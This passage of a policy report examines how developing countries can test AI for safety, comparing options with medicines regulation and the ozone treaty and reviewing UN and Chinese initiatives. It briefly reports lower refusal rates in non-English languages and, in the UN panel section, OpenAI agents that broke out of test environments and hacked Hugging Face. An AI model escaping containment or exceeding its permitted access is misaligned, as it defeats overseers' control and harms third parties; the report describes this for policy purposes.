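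Newer work suggests that the language gap persists beyond the models used in the joint tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, warns that safety training can weaken in other languages, particularly those with little text, and when a request mixes languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports such a gap for Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding questions about copyright, the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, a rate of 9.3%. The gap between English and the rest is too large to be due to chance. The differences among the other five languages are too small to rank them, since the best had five unsafe answers and the worst eight. One machine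 translated the requests and another graded the answers, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

### Four ways to organise testing

A full national institute gives a government the most control, because its own staff decide what to test and when. It also needs a steady budget and perhaps twenty or thirty specialists, whom AI companies can easily lure away with higher pay. Such an institute could suit Brazil, whose companies adapt models that few foreign testers will examine in Portuguese. In Malawi, it would probably take the country's best engineers away from the health and tax systems.

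India chose a central office that works with universities, in what the government calls a hub-and-spoke model. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras already has a centre for responsible AI, and universities in different states could supply graders for different languages. The office would still have to negotiate access to closed AI models, keep dangerous results secret and turn academic papers into advice for ministries. Universities also depend on short-term grants, which makes it hard for them to test every new version of a model.

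India's government announced its AI safety institute in January 2025, but eighteen months later a minister told parliament that it was still being established, as ANI (2026) reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*. In October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

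In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, agreed to establish an AI Safety Network through which members could pool resources for testing. Singapore could then share its equipment and experience with members that have neither, and Malay-speaking countries could write one set of questions together. In the joint test, however, models drifted from Malay into Indonesian, so even close neighbours need their own graders. Members may also disagree about what to test, especially where one government regards criticism of itself as harmful content. Each member would still need someone at home who could act on the results.

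The cheapest arrangement is to use another country's tests. Regulators call this reliance, and they have long practised it with medicines.

### What medicines regulators share and what they check again

Small medicines regulators seldom have the staff to do a full review of a new drug. Under a procedure run by the World Health Organization (WHO), a manufacturer can let the WHO share its full assessment and factory inspection reports with the national regulator. The regulator confirms that the drug is the same, considers local conditions, and aims to decide within 90 days. It remains responsible for the decision and can reject the drug.

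A tablet that keeps for two years at 25°C and 60% humidity may spoil sooner in a hotter, more humid country, where the standard storage test uses 30°C and 75%. The drug regulator there can therefore accept the existing clinical trials but still ask for new storage data. AI tests could be divided in a similar way, with some results accepted from abroad and other tests repeated under local conditions.

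| Question | What a country could accept from others | What it should check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help make a weapon or break into computers? | Nearly all of the capability tests | Whether the model on sale is the version tested |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Tests in English and other shared languages | Refusals in local languages and mixed speech |
| Does it help with fraud? | General tests of phishing and impersonation | Local payment services, officials and scams |
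| Is its medical advice correct? | Tests of general medical knowledge | Local diseases, guidelines and ways of describing symptoms |
| Does a clinic or ministry use it safely? | Test methods and software | An audit of the service itself |

Relying on others' test reports is in some ways riskier for AI than for medicines. A drug maker needs approval to change a tablet's formula, but an AI developer may update a model every few weeks, so an old report may describe a model that no longer exists. Testers may also keep their most important results secret, for good reasons. The WHO's procedure works because the national regulator sees the full report in confidence, and most AI institutes have no such arrangement with developing countries.

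A country that relies on another country's test results also has to consider the tester's aims. In 2025 the US Commerce Department gave its AI testing centre the added task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre's measurements may still be excellent, but a Kenyan regulator deciding whether to restrict an American model would be wise to seek a second opinion.

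### Kenya's part in the international network

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first good-practice guide for outside evaluators. Adan and colleagues had found no further joint test by October.

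Kenya's role grew between the tests. In the ten-language exercise, its staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. For the agent tests, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, adding dangers that Kenyans face. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no compute of its own.

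Adan and colleagues see this as a problem of control, because a country that depends on someone else's equipment cannot choose what to test, or repeat a test the next year, on its own. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least part of a test. They also admit that Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya and may have chosen it. Specialising is sensible if Singapore has a good platform and Kenya has good Kiswahili graders.

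Kenya need not keep depending on others for the ten-language test. The questions and Singapore's testing software are public, and anyone can download Gemma. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter version that Singapore tested needs about 13.5 GB of memory, which a good home computer has. So Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili test without anyone's permission, and try newer models too. It would depend on others much more to test closed models or to test for dangerous capabilities.

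### The research network launched in New Delhi

Most developing countries will not have a safety institute soon. This was one reason for the research network launched at the AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. The network uses two names, the Global South AI Safety Research Network and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are research and civil society organisations: Digital Futures Lab in India, IIT Madras's responsible AI centre, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Governments are not members, though India's AI mission has promised support.

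The founders planned five projects for the first year: building multilingual tests, classifying harms to women so that people can report them consistently, advising governments on buying AI, studying how AI affects jobs, and checking whether AI tools help doctors. The work on purchasing could matter most, because it would let a ministry act on a bad test result. The network has no power to demand access to a model, so it will depend on companies' goodwill. At the summit, leading developers made voluntary promises to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual tests.

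Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late". He pointed out that Kenya was alone in the official network, and said researchers needed compute and practice at attacking models before they could test them properly. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that too many AI safety networks were starting at once. A country with only three qualified people can't usefully spread them across all of these networks.

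### Do institutes study the wrong risks?

Critics say safety institutes concentrate on what the newest models might do and neglect the harm existing systems already cause. Thigo wanted safety to include bias, misinformation and damage to the environment. Some institutes have narrowed their work. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025, and observers took this as a sign that it would leave bias to others. The international network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

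This criticism does not fit the joint tests very well, because they covered privacy, fraud and ordinary crime, and the ten-language test used models that anyone could download. The criticism is stronger if it concerns services rather than risks, since the institutes tested models in a laboratory and none of the joint tests examined a working chatbot in a clinic or a bank. Singapore's institute has since published advice on testing whole systems, including how to create realistic conditions and choose representative data.

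Frontier tests also matter to countries that use no frontier models. Open-weight models reach similar abilities within months, and a criminal can use one to attack a hospital in Malawi whether or not the hospital uses AI. But a small team in Malawi would add little to the frontier testing done by Britain's hundred specialists, while a test of a maternity chatbot in Chichewa might not happen unless Malawians did it. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision the test will inform, try a quick test first, and go deeper only if it finds a problem.

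India and Brazil cannot leave frontier testing to others as easily as most developing countries can. If one of their laboratories trained a model with dangerous abilities, their own governments would have to decide whether the laboratory could publish the weights, and might not want to show the model to a foreign institute first. For most other developing countries, it makes sense to rely on frontier tests run elsewhere and spend local money on local services. This requires richer institutes to share their results promptly and sometimes run tests that other countries request, but nothing currently obliges them to do either.

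## Treaties that set different duties for richer and poorer countries

A treaty could oblige richer countries to share test results and pay for tests in Kiswahili or Bemba. In return, poorer countries might accept common rules on the most dangerous models. Governments have made similar bargains over the climate, patents, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and the ozone treaty has the best record.

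### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let developing countries make the cuts ten years late as long as their consumption of the main chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does.

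A country of 50 million people could therefore consume up to 15,000 tonnes a year. Its cuts were measured from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from that limit if it was lower. If the country had averaged 5,000 tonnes, a 50% cut would bring it down to 2,500. Naming those years in the 1987 treaty was a weakness, because a government could raise its starting point by letting factories use more CFCs in the meantime.

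China and India at first stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which let them delay their cuts but promised only to "facilitate" aid. At 0.3 kilograms a head, their roughly two billion people could have used 600,000 tonnes of the controlled chemicals a year, more than half of world use in 1986. Rich countries therefore had a strong reason to pay them to join, and in 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so the fund may not be the only reason they joined.

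The fund pays "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator maker planned to spend $1 million on a production line that used CFCs, and a line without them would cost $1.4 million, the fund would pay the $400,000 difference. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. If members cannot agree on how to run the fund, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. Neither group can outvote the other, which *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls "almost revolutionary".

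The treaty also links developing countries' duties to the help they receive. A developing country that has done all it can, but lacks the promised money or technology, can notify the secretariat. Nobody can then start the non-compliance procedure against it until the members have met and decided what to do. The country still has the duty, but it has a way to complain that the rich countries have not kept their promises.

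The extra time ends on a fixed date for each chemical. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs by 2010, 14 years after rich countries, which had brought their own deadline forward. A country does not automatically leave the developing group when it gets richer, and South Korea and Qatar are still in it. Members have dealt with some differences within the group by dividing it. Under the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan and several Gulf states must freeze their use in 2028 and cut it by 85% by 2047.

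### Whether the ozone money arrived

By 2025 rich countries had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had paid out $3.90 billion and supported projects in 144 countries, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Cheap substitutes also helped a great deal, so nobody can say how much of this the fund achieved by itself.

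Funding is less generous now. During the negotiations in Kigali, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel estimated developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029. Members agreed on $695 million, or 41% to 57% of the estimate. The secretariat calls the sum adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said it did not match the need. Only $360 million of it is new. The other $335 million was left over from earlier years, so a shortage of money is not the only thing that slows projects.

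### The illegal CFC-11

Emissions of CFC-11 rose after the 2010 ban, from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in 2014–2018, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the American atmospheric agency. They should have fallen steadily as old foam and refrigerators leaked what they had left. NOAA and a second network found the rise by measuring the air at 13 remote sites. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with a model of the winds to work out how much came from eastern China. Emissions there had roughly doubled, from 7,200 to 15,000 tonnes a year. Two related chemicals rose as well, which suggests that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not just releasing old stock.

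China was still a developing country under the treaty, and in 1999 the fund had agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC production. The money and extra time did not stop everyone from cheating. After scientists reported the problem in 2018, the Chinese government and industry acted, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about 5,000 tonnes in eastern China and 52,000 worldwide. Park and colleagues think this avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. Some of the global rise is still unexplained because there are too few monitoring stations to trace it.

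An exemption in the treaty may do more lasting damage than the cheating did. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that continuing industrial emissions are holding the recovery back.

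### Climate, patents and nuclear technology

The treaties on these subjects choose countries in different ways, and their promises of help have been harder to enforce.

| Treaty | Who gets different treatment | What they get | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries below 0.3 kg a head | Ten more years and their agreed extra costs | Fixed date for each chemical |
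| Kyoto Protocol (climate, 1997) | Countries outside a list drawn up in 1992 | No binding limits on emissions | No end date |
| Paris Agreement (climate, 2015) | Every country, through its own pledge | A target it sets itself, and finance if it is developing | New pledge every five years |
| TRIPS (patents and copyright, 1994) | The UN's list of least developed countries | More time and encouragement of technology transfer | July 2034, or on leaving the list |
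| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | Peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons | Never |

Kyoto's fixed list went out of date quickly. It bound countries such as Germany and Japan but not China, which became the largest emitter within about ten years, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement replaced the list with pledges that each country writes for itself. Nearly every country joined, but each is free to pledge very little. A draft decision from the November 2026 climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counts 167 new pledges. It puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries carry them all out, which is an improvement on the more than 4°C in some projections from before Paris but still well above the agreement's goal.

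Rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached $83 billion that year and passed the goal in 2022, with loans making up most of the public money. In 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. Fortune (2024) reported that developing countries' contributions would remain voluntary, but that what countries such as China provide through development banks would count toward the goal. The smaller Adaptation Fund, which helps countries cope with a hotter climate, received pledges of $134.93 million at the 2025 summit, less than half its $300 million target, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*.

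TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, gave the least developed countries until 2006 to introduce most of its protections, and members have since extended the deadline three times. Many of these countries are glad of the delay, and Bangladesh built a large generic medicines industry without having to grant patents on drugs. They have benefited less from the agreement's requirement that rich governments give their companies incentives to transfer technology, which does not specify how much or how to measure it. Suerie Moon, a scholar of global health, read the reports that rich countries filed between 1999 and 2007. Most of the programmes listed did not specifically target the least developed countries, and many did not transfer technology at all.

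The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets different duties for countries with and without nuclear weapons, regardless of wealth. Germany and Japan agreed not to acquire them, while China, which was very poor in 1968, kept its own. In return, the countries without weapons got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the others would negotiate disarmament. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, so this exchange has probably helped.

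The civilian nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members can also help a country build weapons. India, which never joined, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules, and some treaty members complained that they were losing what they had been promised. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception that let India buy civilian nuclear technology, even though it still had not joined the treaty. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Some of them may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, but suppliers still have reason to be careful about what they provide.

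### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The climate treaties are based on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR), which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration. All countries share a duty to protect the planet, but how much each must do depends on what it has contributed to the problem and what it can afford. Developing countries have tried to extend the principle to digital technology. According to ITU's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026), the G77, their main negotiating group at the UN, regretted in December 2025 that a UN declaration on the information society had left the principle out.

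In July 2026 two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to AI. CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models in developing countries. It also calls for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote face recognition. The moratorium would bind richer and poorer countries equally, and the networks don't ask for weaker safety rules.

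Contribution to the problem is the weaker of the two grounds for giving countries different duties on AI. Carbon dioxide emitted in the 1950s is still warming the planet, so a country's past emissions fairly measure its part in the problem. Most old AI models do no comparable damage. A model an American company released in 2020 adds almost nothing to today's danger, which comes mainly from the few developers now at the frontier and from those who publish capable models. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an estimate that American chatbots received 93% of visits to the main platforms in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. Visits measure market share more than danger, and they leave out downloaded models, many of which are Chinese.

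The civil society groups mean something else by contribution. They argue that developing countries supply AI companies with cheap labour, minerals, energy and water, while most of the profit and power goes elsewhere. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked for CBDR in an earlier submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), partly to redress the long-term effects of this. If the groups are right, companies owe these countries better wages and prices, and perhaps compensation. But it's hard to derive from this a rule about who should test whether models can help with bioweapons.

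Ability to pay is much easier to apply to AI than responsibility for the problem. A country with two qualified officials cannot do the work of one with two hundred, whoever caused the problem. But the two grounds can produce very different bills. The table splits the cost of a hypothetical $300 million-a-year AI fund, first by each country's share of AI compute, a rough measure of contribution to the problem based on Epoch AI's estimates. It then splits the cost by the UN budget scale for 2025 to 2027, with and without the ozone fund's exemption for developing countries. The ozone fund caps any one country's share at 22%.

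| Rule for sharing the cost | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute | $216 million | $30 million | $54 million |
| UN scale | $66 million | $60 million | $174 million |
| UN scale, developing countries exempt | $66 million | nothing | $234 million |

China's bill ranges from nothing to $60 million depending on the principle used, and the American one more than triples if compute determines the shares. Each government will probably argue for the principle under which it pays least. Charging frontier developers directly would fit both grounds better, since they create the hazard and can afford to test for it, but their home governments would have to collect the money.

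### A sketch for AI

In the New York University paper *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose an agreement with separate annexes. One would set up a common framework for testing frontier models, and another would help countries get compute, data and skills, perhaps through a voluntary fund. They wrote the paper for the UN's new Dialogue on AI, which cannot negotiate treaties, so governments would have to turn the proposal into binding rules elsewhere.

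An agreement closer to the Montreal Protocol would make the payments compulsory and tie them to particular duties. It might look like this:

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for help with weapons and major cyberattacks, protect the weights, and hold back a model that fails | Any developer of a frontier model, in any country | Before release | The developer |
| Stop a system that is seriously harming people | Every government | At once | The government, with emergency help if it needs it |
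| Register high-risk systems, inspect companies and publish audits | Every government | Three years, or eight for developing countries | The fund pays developing countries' agreed extra costs |

Suppose Zambia needed $400,000 a year for inspectors, audits and tests in Bemba, and already spent $100,000 of that on checking medical software. The fund would pay the other $300,000. If the money came two years late, Zambia would get two more years to complete the paperwork. A Zambian company that built a frontier model would get no extra time for its hazard tests, and a ministry would still have to switch off a program that was wrongly stopping people's pensions.

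The extra time should end when an independent review finds that the regulator can do the work, or after eight years at the latest, provided the money has come. Without a final date, a government might prefer never to pass the review, because passing would end its payments. The fund could reduce that temptation by continuing to pay a smaller share for a few years after a country passes. Giving developing countries equal votes, as the ozone fund does, would help stop donors from paying only for the inspections that suit their own companies.

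### Where AI differs from CFCs

The ozone treaty's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person has no good equivalent in AI. Each extra tonne of CFCs did a little more damage, so a small country with low consumption could not do much harm, whereas a single dangerous AI model is enough to hurt people everywhere. A limit on compute per person would also let India train enormous models while stopping a small country from training modest ones.

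Even a short exemption is risky because a published AI model can be copied. A factory that made an extra 1,000 tonnes of CFCs a year during the ten-year delay would add 10,000 tonnes and then have to stop. But if a developer published a dangerous model during a ten-month delay, criminals everywhere could get copies, and nobody could recall them. The sketch therefore allows extra time for registers and inspections but none for hazard tests.

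Cheating would also be harder to detect. Scientists can detect CFC-11 emissions by sampling the air in another country, but secretly training a model leaves no such trace. Inspectors could look for large data centres by their heavy electricity use and check chip sales, but both methods would miss a dangerous model made by cheaply modifying published weights. Tests can also miss an ability that a more skilled tester or a criminal finds a month later.

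The ozone treaty still has trouble with monitoring. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report. At Kigali in November 2026, members could not agree on how to run new measuring stations in poorly covered regions. EcoPortal reports that possible host countries were worried about legal liability and control of their data. Governments that hesitate to host air-monitoring stations will be much more reluctant to let foreigners inspect their best AI laboratories.

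Countries can change groups faster in AI than in climate policy. An Indian laboratory might build a frontier model between two meetings of the treaty's members, and a list like Kyoto's would exempt it for years. In the sketch, the laboratory would have to run the hazard tests as soon as it built the model, and India's place in the developing group would affect only the deadlines for inspections and audits. An out-of-date list would then waste some money but not leave a dangerous model untested.

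The hardest difference to design around is that AI safety and commercial advantage are closely connected. A refrigerator maker that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators, but a laboratory that gives up a dangerous model may lose its best product to a rival, and its country may suspect that the rival wrote the rule for that purpose. Aid raises a similar problem, because the chips that a safety institute uses for testing can also train models, much as Canada's reactor could make plutonium. Donors could offer time on a shared, monitored computer instead of chips. But the July statement calls for public compute so that developing countries can build their own AI, and they may see little value in a treaty that funds only inspectors.

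Even a well-designed agreement would need the United States, whose president has rejected any global scheme to control AI. The ozone fund also began because rich countries feared what China and India would do without it. India could bargain the same way in AI talks if its laboratories came close to the frontier. Zambia needs the money more but has much less to bargain with, so it would do better to negotiate alongside India and Brazil than to wait for a fund of its own.

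## International funds, training and rule-making bodies

Zambia has the same right as the United States to speak in the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but is much less able to act on what is said there. If a delegation proposed a standard for testing chatbots, an American official could ask the government's testing centre to try it, while a Zambian official would have to rely on someone else's opinion. Taiwan, by contrast, makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no vote at the UN because it is not a member.

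*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, was asked in Geneva in July how developing countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that finding agreement among 193 member states was almost impossible. A seat is easy for a host to offer, so it is worth checking what else comes with it.

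### What each kind of help leaves behind

Developing countries can get five main kinds of help with AI, and each one leaves them with something to maintain.

| Help | Who offers it | What the recipient gets | What the recipient must maintain | A good measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | China, Germany's GIZ, UN agencies, universities | Courses for officials and engineers | Jobs and pay that keep trained people | Graduates doing the work two years later |
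| Compute | Governments, cloud companies, exporters with state backing | Rented hours, credits or servers | Electricity, engineers and replacements | Hours used, and what people built with them |
| Data | Foundations, universities, public agencies | Text, recordings and labelled images | Consent, corrections and new material | Fewer errors in local tests |
| Money | Development banks, foundations, perhaps a UN fund | Grants or loans | A budget for when the grant ends | Services that still run afterwards |
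| Advice to regulators | UN agencies, GIZ, consultants | Draft strategies, laws and assessments | Staff to apply and update them | Completed inspections and corrected faults |

The form of help matters a lot for compute. Suppose a donor gives a university a $300,000 server with eight high-end processors that lasts five years, or $60,000 a year. Renting eight processors around the clock at $4 an hour each would cost about $280,000 a year, so the server is cheaper only if it is busy more than about a fifth of the time. Electricity and an engineer's salary would raise that threshold. The main stage of training Uganda's largest Sunflower model took 64 processor-hours, so a university with a few projects of that size would do better with rented hours. But a foreign government can cut off rented hours, as users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026.

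Advice to regulators often produces only a document. The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), by Secretary-General António Guterres, notes that 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy in 2024, including 84% of the least developed countries. A consultant could write the missing strategies fairly quickly. But the report adds that many countries with strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out, and a consultant who has left the country cannot do follow-up work such as inspecting a hospital.

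Training has the opposite weakness, because trained people can leave. A ministry loses a member of staff if its engineer learns to test models in Shanghai or Berlin and then takes a job in London, even though she has gained a lot from the course. Guterres's report suggests incentives for graduates to stay, but unlike the course, these cost money every year.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

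The UN set up two bodies on AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society.

The panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026. It concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it, according to the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

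Even without making recommendations, the panel can help a country that has no safety institute. In September it published a brief on a group of OpenAI's agents that had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). An official in Malawi can read the brief for free and learn what to ask a company that wants to sell agents to the tax authority. But the panel reviews evidence for the whole world, so the official would still need someone to test the company's product.

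The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. It included more countries than the seven main earlier initiatives, since UNCTAD had counted 118 countries that took part in none of them.

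Before the meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits with developing countries' worries about missing out on the use of AI, though the ranking does not separate rich governments from poor ones. Capacity building and safety also overlap, because a government that wants to test a chatbot's safety in Bemba first has to train testers.

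The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
- Gaps in infrastructure, compute, data, skills and institutions still decide who benefits, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
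- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none of them includes a sum, a deadline or a donor. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries' governments run together, had called for firmer commitments, "backed by financing & measurable progress", in its statement to the meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

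Complaints were about influence as well as money. Participants at a side event on human rights, co-organised by the Global Network Initiative, concluded that international AI forums had not shown how outsiders' contributions shaped the results. They also thought the forums had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the people AI affects.

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities, which is more than the first pair had to do. The General Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after this one, although the panel has a three-year term. Developing countries that want the Dialogue to continue will therefore have to use some of their influence to secure further sessions.

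### The proposed $3 billion fund

Guterres's report also proposed a Global Fund for AI. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0), with unreliable power and hardly any specialists, to "AI developers" (tier 4), which train large models. The fund would concentrate on the lowest two tiers. It would give each country a minimum of skills, compute, data and reusable models, along with a national strategy and a part in international work. The report estimates that a group of countries could move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years with $1 billion to $3 billion.

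In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres chose the top of that range. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes him saying, "Our target is $3 billion". The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared the fund equally, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million to $16 million a year. Singapore spends about $8 million a year on its AI safety institute alone. An equal share would be a useful start for Malawi but would not pay for a large data centre.

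The fund remains a proposal. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, part of its list of promises from the 2024 Global Digital Compact, marks the relevant milestone "Completed", but that milestone was only to submit the report. Public pledges towards the $3 billion are hard to find. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

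All contributions would be voluntary. One idea in the report is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher rate. The report cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The comparison makes the idea look stronger than it is, because governments such as France's required passengers to pay the charge, whereas a platform could stop donating after a bad year.

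The fund's design has some good features. It would publish its contributions and decisions, and independent experts would assess proposals. Recipients would have representatives on the steering committee, though the report does not guarantee them half the votes, which they effectively have in the ozone fund. The fund might also pay countries when they reach agreed milestones, which could discourage waste, but only if the milestones are hard to fake. If it paid for every 100 officials trained, a ministry could send the same officials on three short courses and count them three times. If it paid only for working services, the weakest ministries might never receive the money they need to start one.

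On 5 July 2026, AI centres from 19 countries and organisations launched a smaller scheme, a UN-backed network for capacity building. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) lists Brazil, Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Vietnam and the African Union among the signatories. Centres from China, India and Senegal helped lead the preparations. The members plan to share courses and open up access to compute and data. They don't have to wait for a fund, but how much a centre in Guinea benefits will depend on what the better-equipped members choose to share.

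### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The first signatories included Brazil, Russia, Cuba, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed the agreement, and two months later he warned the Security Council about "technological exclusion".

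Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the official number of founding members was 38. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), making China the first country to ratify it (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China's foreign ministry was then still working to get the organisation running.

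Two accounts of WAICO describe its aims, but neither mentions a power to order a test, fine a developer or stop a release. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation for promoting cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, gives its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

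China has also promised 5,000 AI training places over five years. If it divided them equally among WAICO's 37 other members, each country would get about 135, or 27 a year. An extra 135 people who could run and test AI systems would be a large addition for Togo but would hardly matter for Brazil. The benefit also depends heavily on the course, since a one-week seminar and a two-year degree each count as one place.

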